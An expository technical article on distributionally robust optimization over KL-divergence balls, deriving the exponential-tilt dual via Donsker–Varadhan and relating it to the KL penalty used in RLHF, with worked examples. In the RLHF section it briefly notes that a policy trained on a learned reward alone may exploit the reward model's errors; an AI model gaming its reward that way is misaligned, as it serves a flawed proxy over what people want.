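# Exponential tilting as the dual of distributionally robust optimization over a KL ball

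## Background: worst-case expected reward, KL divergence and tilting

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for making decisions when the probabilities are themselves uncertain. The decision-maker scores each option by its lowest expected reward under any probability distribution in a chosen set, then takes the option with the highest score. One common choice is the set of all distributions within a given Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a best estimate. The worst distribution in that set is the best estimate reweighted by an exponential function of the reward, a reweighting called exponential tilting. Exponential tilting also solves a seemingly different problem, in which an agent earns reward but is penalized for departing from a standard way of behaving.

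Suppose an option yields a reward r that depends on an uncertain outcome. A decision-maker with a distribution P over outcomes ordinarily scores the option by its expected reward E_P[r], the average of r weighted by P. Hu and Hong, in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call P the nominal distribution, meaning the best available estimate, often obtained by fitting a model to data. This estimate is usually somewhat wrong, and choosing the top-scoring option makes the error matter more, since an option can score highest partly because P overstates its expected reward. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that different fields discovered this effect separately and gave it different names, including the optimizer's curse and overfitting.

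The example used in most of what follows is a project that pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Under P, the chance of success is 0.9. A safe alternative always pays 0.8. The project has the higher expected reward under P, 0.9 compared with 0.8. If the true chance of success is 0.75, the safe alternative is the better choice, but the expected reward under P doesn't reflect the risk that P is wrong.

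### KL divergence and the KL ball

To ask how badly P might mislead, one needs a measure of how far another distribution Q lies from it. The KL divergence of Q from P is

KL(Q||P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)],

the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. In the example, a Q with even odds of success has KL(Q||P) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats.

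The divergence is the average amount by which one observation drawn from Q raises the log-likelihood of Q relative to that of P, which helps in judging whether a given value is large. At 0.1 nats, about 30 independent observations bring the expected log-likelihood ratio to 3, a likelihood ratio of roughly 20 to 1. So a few dozen observations would probably be enough to distinguish Q from P at this divergence, but a handful probably would not.

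KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the two distributions in the example gives KL(P||Q) ≈ 0.37 instead of 0.51. KL(Q||P) is infinite if Q gives any weight to an outcome that is impossible under P, but it can be finite when Q gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under P. For example, if the project always succeeds under Q, then KL(Q||P) = log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 nats, while KL(P||Q) is infinite.

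A KL ball of radius ρ around P is the set of all Q with KL(Q||P) ≤ ρ. Every distribution in the ball gives zero probability to any event that has zero probability under P. For the project, the ball of radius 0.1 contains all success probabilities from about 0.743 to about 0.999. KL divergence is asymmetric, so making P the first argument gives a different set, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, and at the same radius that set extends down to about 0.718. Here P is the second argument unless stated otherwise.

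### Exponential tilting

Tilting a distribution means multiplying each probability by the exponential of some multiple s of a quantity, then rescaling so that the total is one. With reward as the quantity,

Q_s(x) = P(x) exp(s·r(x)) / E_P[exp(s·r)].

A positive s shifts weight toward outcomes with high reward, and a negative s toward outcomes with low reward. Actuaries call this the Esscher transform, after Fredrik Esscher, who introduced it in 1932. The Boltzmann distribution in physics has the same form, with energy in place of reward, and changing the temperature tilts it.

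The denominator is the moment-generating function of the reward, and its logarithm is the log-moment-generating function, Λ(s) = log E_P[exp(s·r)]. The slope Λ′(s) is the expected reward under Q_s, and the KL divergence of Q_s from P, in nats, is sΛ′(s) − Λ(s). These formulas require E_P[exp(s·r)] to be finite, which always holds for bounded rewards.

Now imagine an adversary who wants to make the project look bad and must pay λ for each nat of divergence from P. The adversary's best tilt, for reasons that belong to the derivation of the dual formula, has s = −1/λ. Success keeps weight 0.9·exp(−1/λ), failure keeps weight 0.1·exp(0) = 0.1, and the odds of success become 9·exp(−1/λ). On a 0/1 reward, then, the tilt multiplies the odds by exp(−1/λ) and does nothing else. The lower the price, the harder the tilt:

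| Price λ | Odds of success | Probability of success | Divergence from P (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no tilt | 9.00 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.46 | 0.845 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 3.31 | 0.768 | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.549 | 0.408 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.142 | 1.584 |

Small tilts produce little KL divergence. Lowering the probability of success by about five points gives a divergence of 0.015 nats, and lowering it by thirteen gives 0.073. At λ ≈ 0.88 the tilted distribution reaches the edge of the ball of radius 0.1, where the probability of success is 0.743.

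If the reward is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the same tilt leaves it normal with the same variance and lowers the mean to μ − σ²/λ. Hu and Hong likewise find that when the nominal distribution is normal and the cost is linear in the uncertain quantities, the worst-case distribution is also normal, with a shifted mean. (They minimize costs, so their tilt has a plus sign in the exponent where a tilt on rewards has a minus.) They contrast this with much of robust optimization, where the worst-case distribution often puts all its probability on a few points. A tilted distribution spreads its probability over the same outcomes as P, which makes it a more plausible alternative to P.

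### Distributionally robust optimization

For a set of distributions 𝒬, DRO chooses the option that maximizes

min over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[r].

In the earlier choice between the project and its safe alternative, if the set is the KL ball of radius 0.1, the project's worst expected reward is 0.743. The safe option gives a reward of 0.8 under every Q, so DRO selects it, whereas maximizing expected reward selected the project. At a radius of 0.05, the project's worst expected reward is between 0.78 and 0.8, so DRO still selects the safe option. It selects the project only when the radius is below about 0.04.

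DRO grew out of two older methods. Stochastic programming, which Beale and Dantzig introduced independently in 1955, optimizes expected reward under a distribution that it treats as known. Robust optimization, which Soyster proposed in 1973, uses no probabilities and guards against the worst outcome in a set. Rahimian and Mehrotra, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place DRO between the two. It reduces to stochastic programming if its set of distributions contains only the true one, and to robust optimization if the set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes. As its radius grows from zero, where it contains only P, a KL ball covers this whole range, provided that P gives every possible outcome positive probability. For the project, the ball includes certain failure once the radius reaches log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3 nats, and increasing the radius further does not change the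 worst case.

The idea predates Soyster. In 1958 Herbert Scarf worked out how much a newsvendor should order to maximize the worst-case expected profit when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Early research mainly studied sets of distributions defined this way. But very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so, as Kuhn and colleagues explain, these sets include implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. This was one reason researchers turned to balls around an estimated distribution, which can shrink as data accumulate.

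The standard justification in economics for considering the worst case in a set of probability distributions begins with a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds red and black balls in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever color they have to bet on. No single probability distribution for the unknown urn can explain this, since it would have to give both red and black a probability below one half. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) shows which axioms lead to such behavior. It keeps the usual requirements that a person's ranking of options be complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic, but weakens the classical independence axiom, under which mixing two options with any third must leave their order unchanged. In the weaker version,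 this must hold only when the third option is constant, with the same prospects in every state of the world. The paper also adds an axiom of uncertainty aversion, by which a person indifferent between two options finds a mixture of them at least as good as either, and so may prefer to hedge.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive from these axioms a utility function and a closed, convex set of probability distributions such that the person ranks options by their minimum expected utility over the set. This is DRO with utility as the reward, so the result answers the objection that worst-case reasoning is just pessimism with no consistent preferences behind it. But the theorem doesn't determine which set to use, and a KL ball is one of many closed, convex sets that qualify.

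The argument for KL divergence in particular is more practical. Hu and Hong recommend it because it is a widely accepted measure of the distance between distributions and because it makes the worst case tractable. In terms of rewards, the minimum over infinitely many distributions becomes a maximization over one extra number, with the log-moment-generating function in the objective. They admit that there may be no practical guideline for setting the radius, especially for continuous distributions. Tractability is a good reason for an engineer to use a KL ball, but a much weaker reason to believe that the true distribution lies in one. Any attempt to justify a KL penalty by robustness has the same weakness.

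### KL-penalized choice

In the other problem that produces a tilt, the distribution belongs to the agent. An agent chooses among actions a by way of a policy π, a probability distribution over the actions, and each action has a reward r(a). There is also a reference policy π0, a standard way of behaving, and the agent pays β for each nat by which its own policy departs from it. KL-penalized choice means picking the π that maximizes

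E_π[r] − β·KL(π||π0).

The solution is

π*(a) = π0(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short, and *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) gives it in a few lines. By the definition of π*, r(a)/β equals log π*(a) + log Z − log π0(a). Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β·KL(π||π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

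So the agent's policy is the reference policy, tilted toward high reward. Suppose that π0 gives probability 0.1 to an action with reward 1, and that every other action has reward 0. The action's probability rises to 0.23 at β = 1 and to 0.86 at β = 0.25. These are the failure probabilities in the table above at λ = 1 and λ = 0.25, because the arithmetic is the same with success and failure exchanged. A very large β keeps the policy close to π0. As β approaches zero, the policy "concentrates on responses with maximal reward among those supported by the reference" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). An action that π0 never takes therefore stays at probability zero for every positive β, whatever its reward.

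Developers of language models use KL-penalized choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human preference data and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model by sampling responses and scoring them with the reward model. An action here is a whole response to a prompt, the policy is the language model, and the reference policy is typically the model before the last step. The reward is a proxy reward, a learned stand-in for what people want. The usual reason for the penalty, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) adds a second purpose,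 keeping the model's language fluent. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, many training algorithms optimize only an approximation of the penalized objective, so a trained model need not match the exact tilt.

### Does robustness explain the penalty?

An adversary with a KL penalty of λ per nat tilts the distribution of outcomes toward low reward, and an agent with a KL penalty of β per nat tilts its own policy toward high reward. This resemblance suggests that the agent's penalty may be justified as protection against the worst case. That explanation would suit language models, where the stated worry is that the reward may be wrong. Practice fits the explanation loosely. Some developers drop the penalty when a fixed rule scores the response, which leaves less room for error than a learned reward does. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β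 = 0 for rewards of this kind.

This resemblance alone does not show that robustness justifies the KL penalty. In DRO the divergence measures error in the decision-maker's beliefs, whereas in KL-penalized choice it measures the distance between two policies, and the agent has no doubt about either. Deriving the penalty from DRO would require specifying what the adversary may change and how those changes are penalized, then showing that an agent facing that adversary would choose a penalty of β per nat. That argument would justify the penalty only as protection against a wrong reward, and its use to preserve fluency would need a separate justification.

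Theorists more often appeal to a rival explanation based on generalization bounds, in particular PAC-Bayes bounds, which use a KL term to limit how far the true average loss can exceed the observed one. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) applies PAC-Bayes tools to training from human feedback. It distinguishes the error due to a finite sample from the error due to using a reward model on responses unlike those it learned from. How the two explanations compare depends largely on which of these errors a KL penalty controls, and on whether a worst-case argument gives any better control of it.

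## Deriving the dual from the Donsker–Varadhan formula

Both explanations of the KL penalty, by robustness and by generalization bounds, rest on one identity, the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For a probability distribution P and a bounded function f of the outcome,

log E_P[exp f] = sup over Q of { E_Q[f] − KL(Q||P) }.

The left side is a log-moment-generating function. The right side is the best result available to someone who picks a distribution Q to make the average of f large and pays one unit for each nat by which Q departs from P. The best choice is P tilted by f,

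P_f(x) = P(x) exp(f(x)) / E_P[exp f].

The proof takes two lines in Alquier (2021), *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*. By the definition of P_f, the logarithm of P_f/P is f − log E_P[exp f]. Subtracting its average under Q from KL(Q||P) gives KL(Q||P_f), so

E_Q[f] − KL(Q||P) = log E_P[exp f] − KL(Q||P_f).

As in the agent's problem, Q appears on the right only in a KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when Q equals P_f. The maximum of the left side is therefore log E_P[exp f]. This argument uses only the fact that KL divergence is never negative. That fact follows from Jensen's inequality, because −KL(Q||R) is the average under Q of log(R/Q), which is at most the logarithm of the average of R/Q, and that average is at most 1.

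The identity also implies that every other Q falls short of the maximum by exactly its KL divergence from the tilt. For the project, with f = −r, the maximum log E_P[exp f] is −0.841. Choosing Q = P gives −0.9, and the gap of 0.059 is the KL divergence of P from its tilt.

If f is unbounded, the tilt might not exist. It exists when E_P[exp f] is finite, and it attains the supremum when f also has a finite mean under the tilt. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026), which uses the formula to study how a planner would reallocate job opportunities, imposes conditions of this kind and says they "are not technical decoration". For a worst-case reward, the condition concerns the lower tail. If that tail is too heavy, the worst case is minus infinity at every positive radius.

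Alquier traces the formula to Solomon Kullback for finitely many outcomes and to Donsker and Varadhan (1975), *Asymptotic evaluation of certain Markov process expectations for large time. I. II*, for the general case. Donsker and Varadhan were studying the long-run behavior of random processes, not robustness or learning.

### An adversary who pays a fixed price

Now set f = −r/λ and multiply both sides by −λ. The sign change turns the supremum into an infimum:

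−λ log E_P[exp(−r/λ)] = inf over Q of { E_Q[r] + λ·KL(Q||P) }.

The left side is the entropic value, written V(λ) from here on. It is the lowest total an adversary can reach when each nat of divergence adds λ to it, and the minimizing Q is the tilt with s = −1/λ. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same substitution, using the reciprocal of λ as its parameter.

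The entropic value V(λ) is the expected reward under the tilted distribution plus the KL penalty, and is easy to confuse with the expected reward alone. At λ = 1, the adversary lowers the project's success rate to 0.768 and incurs a penalty of 0.073, so V(1) = 0.841.

As a function of λ, V is the minimum of a family of lines, one for each Q, with intercept E_Q[r] and slope KL(Q||P). V is therefore concave, and its slope at each λ is the KL divergence from P of the optimal tilt at that λ. As λ grows, the optimal tilt approaches P and V approaches the mean E_P[r]. As λ falls to zero, V falls to the lowest reward possible under P.

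Control engineers used this quantity before they had the robust interpretation. In 1973 David Jacobson proposed choosing a controller by the average of an exponential of its cost, an approach now called risk-sensitive control. Jacobson solved the problem for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, and found it equivalent to a deterministic game against an opponent. Peter Whittle later proposed an approximate solution, for small noise, for nonlinear systems that the controller only partly observes. James and Baras (1994) call those results "not rigorous, but very insightful".

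Dupuis, James and Petersen (2000), in *Robust Properties of Risk–Sensitive Control*, explain the link to robustness with the Donsker–Varadhan formula. They treat P as the model used for design and Q as the true system. Since V(λ) is an infimum over all Q, it satisfies, for each particular Q,

E_Q[r] ≥ V(λ) − λ·KL(Q||P).

(They work with costs, so their inequality is reversed.) The left side is the expected reward under the true system, which nobody can compute in advance. We can compute V(λ), on the right, from the design model alone. An engineer who maximizes V(λ) therefore raises a lower bound on the true performance, and that bound falls by λ for each nat of KL divergence of the true system from the design model.

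### From a price to a radius

In DRO over a KL ball the adversary pays nothing but has a budget. Every Q in the ball has KL(Q||P) ≤ ρ, so the last inequality gives E_Q[r] ≥ V(λ) − λρ. This holds at every positive λ, and the decision-maker can use whichever λ gives the highest floor. The result is a lower bound on the worst case. The bound turns out to be exact:

inf over KL(Q||P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[r] = sup over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E_P[exp(−r/λ)] − λρ }.

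To show that the bound loses nothing, it is enough to find one λ whose tilt lies exactly on the edge of the ball. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization* supplies the necessary fact. As 1/λ increases, the divergence of the tilt from P grows at the rate of 1/λ times the variance of the reward under the tilt. Unless the reward is constant, that rate is positive. So as the price falls from infinity toward zero, the divergence climbs continuously from zero and passes each value in its range exactly once. Let λ* be the price at which it equals ρ, and Q* the corresponding tilt. Then

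E_{Q*}[r] = V(λ*) − λ*·KL(Q*||P) = V(λ*) − λ*ρ.

Q* belongs to the ball, so the worst case is no higher than this number, and by the lower bound it is no lower. The worst-case distribution is therefore

Q*(x) = P(x) exp(−r(x)/λ*) / E_P[exp(−r/λ*)],

with λ* fixed by the condition KL(Q*||P) = ρ. Calculus leads to the same condition. The slope of V(λ) − λρ is the divergence of the tilt minus ρ, which is zero at the maximum.

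Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, brought this pair of problems into economics. Their decision-maker has one approximating model and fears that the data come from a perturbation of it. They show that the penalty problem and the constraint problem are Legendre transforms of each other. Writing W(ρ) for the worst case over the ball,

V(λ) = min over ρ ≥ 0 of { W(ρ) + λρ }, and W(ρ) = max over λ ≥ 0 of { V(λ) − λρ }.

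They also note that Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory leaves the set of distributions unspecified, and that the ball supplies one built from a single model. In this pair, λ* is a Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the worst case falls as the radius grows. For the project at ρ = 0.1, where λ* is about 0.88, widening the ball by 0.01 nats lowers the worst-case success rate by about 0.009. We can't tell from the algebra whether a decision-maker should hold λ or the radius fixed.

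### Hu and Hong's derivation

The argument above starts with the tilt and checks that it works. Hu and Hong say that earlier derivations, including Hansen and Sargent's, worked the same way, finding the solution heuristically and then verifying it with Jensen's inequality. Hu and Hong's own derivation, restated below for rewards, reaches the tilt without guessing it first.

The first step is to replace the unknown distribution Q with the likelihood ratio L(x) = Q(x)/P(x). Any nonnegative L whose average under P is 1 corresponds to some Q. The expected reward under Q becomes E_P[rL] and the divergence becomes E_P[L log L], so both are now expectations under the known distribution P. The adversary's problem is to minimize E_P[rL] over all such L, subject to E_P[L log L] ≤ ρ.

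In this form the problem is convex. The objective is linear in L, and y log y is convex, so any mixture of two permitted likelihood ratios is also permitted. Any local minimum is therefore a global minimum.

The next step attaches a multiplier λ to the divergence constraint and a multiplier c to the condition that L average to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to L to zero, outcome by outcome, gives

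r(x) + λ(log L(x) + 1) + c = 0.

Solving for L(x) gives a constant times exp(−r(x)/λ), and the averaging condition fixes the constant at 1/E_P[exp(−r/λ)]. The exponential appears because the derivative of y log y contains a logarithm. Substituting this L into the Lagrangian gives V(λ) − λρ, the function the dual maximizes.

This derivation minimizes over L before maximizing over λ, whereas the original problem has the opposite order. Hu and Hong justify the exchange by exhibiting a saddle point, a pair (λ*, L*) such that L* minimizes the Lagrangian at λ* and λ* maximizes it at L*. When a saddle point exists, the two orders give the same value. The first condition holds by construction. For the second, λ multiplies E_P[L* log L*] − ρ, and the condition that fixes λ* makes this difference zero. The Lagrangian at L* is then the same for every λ, so λ* maximizes it.

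*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) replaces the last step with Slater's condition, which guarantees equality in a convex problem if some candidate satisfies the constraint strictly. For ρ > 0, P does so because its divergence from itself is zero. At ρ = 0, no candidate satisfies the constraint strictly, but the ball contains only P, and the dual formula yields E_P[r] as λ → ∞. The paper uses the dual to train language models. Its outcomes are spans of text within responses, and the worst-case distribution gives more weight to spans with a high loss.

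This dual is what makes KL balls tractable. A decision-maker choosing an option x with reward r(x, ξ), where ξ is the uncertain outcome, can maximize

−λ log E_P[exp(−r(x, ξ)/λ)] − λρ

over x and λ together. If the reward is concave in x, so is this objective in the pair. When the expectation has no closed form, an average over draws from P can stand in for it. Hu and Hong show that, in the convex case, the optimal value and the set of optimal solutions converge to the true ones as the number of draws grows.

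Constraining the adversary beyond the KL ball changes the exponent of the tilt. In *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes*, the chosen distribution must also keep a fixed mean. The solution is still an exponential tilt, but its exponent gains a term proportional to the quantity whose mean is fixed, and one scalar equation determines the coefficient. The exponent would change in the same way if the adversary had to match an accurately measured average.

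With other measures of divergence the method survives and the exponential goes. Melo (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention*, derives duals for the φ-divergences, which average a convex function φ of the ratio Q/P. KL divergence is the case φ(t) = t log t − t + 1. The general dual of a worst-case expected reward is

sup over λ ≥ 0 and c of { c − λρ − λ E_P[φ*((c − r)/λ)] },

where φ* is the convex conjugate of φ, the largest value of st − φ(t) over t ≥ 0. For KL divergence φ*(s) is exp(s) − 1. The best c is then exactly V(λ), so c drops out and only λ is left to find. For most other choices of φ, both numbers have to be found together.

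### When the radius reaches the worst outcome

So far λ* has been positive, which requires some tilt to reach the edge of the ball. If the worst reward has positive probability κ under P, the divergence of the tilt is bounded. As λ falls to zero, the tilt's probability of the worst reward approaches one, and its divergence approaches log(1/κ). If the radius is at least log(1/κ), the adversary can make the worst reward certain, and a larger radius doesn't help it. The multiplier is then zero, and V(0), understood as a limit, is the worst reward.

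Hu and Hong prove that λ* = 0 exactly when the worst reward is finite, P gives it positive probability κ, and ρ ≥ log(1/κ). The threshold comes from the slope of the dual objective near λ = 0, which is log(1/κ) − ρ. When ρ exceeds log(1/κ), the objective decreases from the start, and because it is concave, its maximum is at zero. For the project, κ is 0.1, so the threshold is about 2.3 nats, the radius at which the ball first contains certain failure.

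When the reward has a continuous distribution, the worst-case mean stays above the minimum reward at every finite radius. For r uniform between 0 and 1, the worst-case mean at the same radius of 2.3 nats is about 0.037, and each additional nat divides it by roughly e.

According to Melo, a worst-case distribution under KL ambiguity cannot give any outcome zero probability. This is true whenever λ* is positive, because an exponential is never zero. But in the corner, where λ* = 0, the worst-case distribution gives zero probability to every outcome except the worst.

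### The project, worked from both sides

For the project the dual at ρ = 0.1 is the maximum over λ of

−λ log(0.9·exp(−1/λ) + 0.1) − 0.1λ.

Each λ gives a valid lower bound on the worst-case success rate:

| Price λ | Entropic value V(λ) | Deduction λρ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.538 | 0.025 | 0.513 |
| 0.5 | 0.753 | 0.050 | 0.703 |
| 0.88 | 0.831 | 0.088 | 0.743 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.100 | 0.741 |
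| 2 | 0.874 | 0.200 | 0.674 |

A direct calculation on the primal side also checks the dual value, without using duality. Any success rate inside the ball is an upper bound on the worst case, because the adversary could choose it. Rates of 0.75 and 0.744 are inside, with divergences of 0.092 and 0.0990 nats, while 0.743 is just outside at 0.1002. The worst case therefore lies between 0.743 and 0.744, which agrees with the dual value of 0.7431. The adversary has lowered the odds of success from 9 to about 2.89. The logarithm of the ratio of the old odds to the new is 1.135, and the multiplier is its reciprocal, 0.88.

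The dual objective is flat near its maximum, so using λ = 1 instead of 0.88 lowers it by less than 0.002. The result is still a guarantee, because a rough value of λ makes the bound slightly pessimistic but never overoptimistic.

Worst-case reasoning with a common radius doesn't change the ranking of options that all pay 0 or 1. The dual value at each λ increases with the nominal success rate, so a project with a rate of 0.9 has a higher worst case than one with 0.85, until the radius is large enough to reduce both to certain failure and they tie. Hu and Hong prove the general version, that minimizing the probability of a bad event and minimizing its worst-case probability have the same solutions except when the radius is that large. The choice between the project and its safe alternative did change, because the adversary cannot lower the alternative's payoff.

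*Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of H2 Synthesis* (Sharifi Kolarijani, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result in control, for linear systems with independent, zero-mean disturbances and a controller that observes the full state. Every feedback rule that is optimal for the standard problem remains optimal when an adversary chooses the disturbance distribution from a set such as a KL ball. Robustness changes the performance the engineer can promise, but the same controller remains optimal. So a robust value below the nominal value is not enough reason to act differently. An argument that derives a KL penalty from robustness also has to show that the adversary lowers the value of some options more than others.

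### A normal reward

Let r be normal with mean μ and variance σ². The expected exponential has a closed form, and the entropic value is

V(λ) = μ − σ²/(2λ).

The shift in the mean, σ²/λ, is twice the deduction in V(λ) because the penalty offsets half of the shift. The divergence is σ²/(2λ²), so the penalty, which is λ times the divergence, equals σ²/(2λ).

For a ball, the dual is the maximum of μ − σ²/(2λ) − λρ. The maximum is at λ* = σ/√(2ρ), where the two deductions are equal, and the worst-case mean is

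μ − σ√(2ρ).

At ρ = 0.1, the adversary can lower the mean by 0.447 standard deviations. The ball thus reduces an option's value in proportion to its standard deviation, while the penalty reduces it in proportion to its variance.

Hu and Hong confirm the ball formula by a second method, which restricts the adversary to normal distributions but lets it change both the mean and the variance. The adversary still keeps the variance unchanged, because changing it would use up some of the allowed divergence without affecting the expected reward. For a portfolio with holdings x, mean returns m and covariance matrix Σ, the worst-case expected return is m·x − √(2ρ)·√(x·Σx). Choosing a robust portfolio therefore means trading off mean return against standard deviation, a problem that standard solvers handle easily.

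### Small radii and the variance approximation

The normal formula holds approximately for any light-tailed reward when the radius is small. For large λ the logarithm in V(λ) expands in powers of 1/λ:

V(λ) = μ − σ²/(2λ) + κ₃/(6λ²) − …

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the reward under P, and κ₃ is its third central moment, E_P[(r − μ)³]. A small radius corresponds to a large λ*, so the terms after the variance matter little, and the maximization is the one just done for the normal case. The worst case is approximately

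E_P[r] − √(2ρ·Var_P(r)).

Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, derives expansions of this type and concludes that the square root of the KL divergence is the right scale for measuring the effect of a wrong model. Quadrupling the radius therefore only doubles the loss, but even a tiny radius can reduce performance noticeably. At ρ = 0.001, the project's worst-case success rate is already about 0.014 below the nominal 0.9. Distinguishing two distributions with a divergence of 0.001 would take around 3,000 observations, by the standard that required 30 at a radius of 0.1.

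The next term in the expansion is ρκ₃/(3σ²). *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020) states it for the best case over a ball. (The paper's text calls κ₃ the kurtosis, but the expansion of V(λ) shows that it must be the third central moment.) Lam notes that in passing from maximization to minimization the square-root term changes sign and the next term does not. For the project σ² is 0.09 and κ₃ is −0.072, which gives the following worst-case success rates:

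| Radius ρ (nats) | Variance only | With third moment | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.858 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| 0.1 | 0.766 | 0.739 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.467 | 0.505 |
| 2.303 | 0.256 | −0.358 | 0 |

At ρ = 0.1, the variance approximation gives 0.766, about 0.023 above the exact value of 0.743. A normal reward with the project's mean and standard deviation would have a worst case of exactly 0.766, so the difference is due to the shape of the distribution. As the adversary lowers the success rate from 0.9 to 0.743, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19 and further tilting moves the mean more, but the approximation holds the variance at 0.09. The variance formula likewise gives too high a worst-case mean for other rewards that are usually good and occasionally very bad. The third-moment term corrects most of the error at small radii, but by a radius of 2.3 nats it gives a negative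 success rate.

A guarantee that holds at every radius needs an explicit allowance for the error. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026) provides the ingredients in a setting where the uncertain outcome is the next state of a system. It applies the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to deviations from the mean and then bounds the log-moment-generating function with Bernstein's inequality, which uses only the variance and the range M of the reward. Choosing the best λ in the resulting bound gives

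worst case ≥ μ − σ√(2ρ) − Mρ.

For the project, with M = 1, this guarantees a success rate of at least 0.666. That is well below the true worst case of 0.743, but unlike 0.766, it is a valid lower bound.

The worst-case distribution simplifies as well. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that at a small radius the adversary changes each probability in proportion to how far its outcome lies from the mean. For rewards,

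Q*(x) ≈ P(x)·{ 1 − √(2ρ/Var_P(r))·(r(x) − E_P[r]) }.

This replaces the exponential in the exponential tilt with a linear function. At ρ = 0.1, it multiplies the project's failure probability by 2.34, compared with 2.57 for the exact tilt.

*Robustness Measures* proves the result for smooth φ-divergences, including KL divergence. Once φ is scaled to have the same curvature as KL divergence at a ratio of 1, the worst case near P is the same to leading order. With φ(t) = (t − 1)²/2, a version of the chi-squared distance, the variance formula is exact for the project at ρ = 0.1 and gives a worst case of 0.766. A decision-maker who fears only small errors in P therefore has a reason to deduct a multiple of the standard deviation, but little reason to prefer KL divergence to other smooth divergences. The exponential form makes a difference only when the adversary can move far enough from P for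 the linear approximation to fail, and at those distances the choice of divergence changes the answer.

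## A fixed radius or a fixed price: ambiguity aversion and risk aversion

Suppose the radius ρ corresponds to the multiplier, or price, λ* for one option. When evaluating that option, a decision-maker who fixes the radius at ρ and another who fixes the price at λ* guard against the same worst-case distribution. For an option with a different spread of rewards, the same radius corresponds to a different price, so the two decision-makers may disagree about which option is better.

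Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*, distinguish constraint preferences from multiplier preferences. Constraint preferences score every option by its worst expected reward over a KL ball of one fixed radius, while multiplier preferences use its entropic value at one fixed multiplier.

### Two normal options

Suppose options A and B both give normally distributed rewards, A with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and B with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2. The robust value of a normal reward is its mean minus σ√(2ρ) under a fixed radius ρ, and its mean minus σ²/(2λ) under a fixed price λ.

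| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Divergence for A (nats) | Divergence for B (nats) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.18 | B |
| Price 1.67 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.007 | A |
| Price 0.33 | −0.50 | 0.54 | 4.5 | 0.18 | B |

The two prices are the multipliers that A and B have at a radius of 0.18. At 1.67, the adversary tilts A as it does in the ball, lowering its mean to 0.40. A's entropic value is 0.70 because it adds the penalty of 0.30 to that mean. The adversary hardly changes B at this price, because B's variance is so low that each nat lowers its mean only slightly. At 0.33, B gets the same tilt as in the ball, but A's worst-case mean falls to −2. A single observation would usually be enough to tell a distribution that far from P apart from it.

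B ranks above A at any fixed radius above 0.125 and at any fixed price below 1.2, so many prices reproduce the ranking of this pair. With more options, there may be no such price. At a radius of 0.18, a sure reward of 0.5 beats B, and A beats a sure reward of 0.35. No fixed price gives both results, because the sure 0.5 beats B only if λ is below 0.2, and A beats the sure 0.35 only if λ is above about 0.77.

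The rules also respond differently to the stakes. Doubling every reward doubles both worst cases over the ball, so B stays ahead. At a fixed price of 1.67, doubling raises A's value to only 0.80 and B's to 1.15, so B overtakes A. A fixed price therefore implies more caution at higher stakes. The price λ is measured in reward per nat, so if the doubling is only a change of units, λ must double too.

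Background risk can reverse the ranking under a fixed radius, but not under a fixed price. Suppose we add independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to each option. At a fixed price, the noise lowers the value of both options by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Over the ball of radius 0.18, A's value falls to 0.15 and B's to −0.01, so A is now ahead. The adversary has a single budget for all the risks, and with B it uses about 96 percent of that budget on the noise. Someone with a fixed radius therefore can't compare A and B without knowing what other risks come with them.

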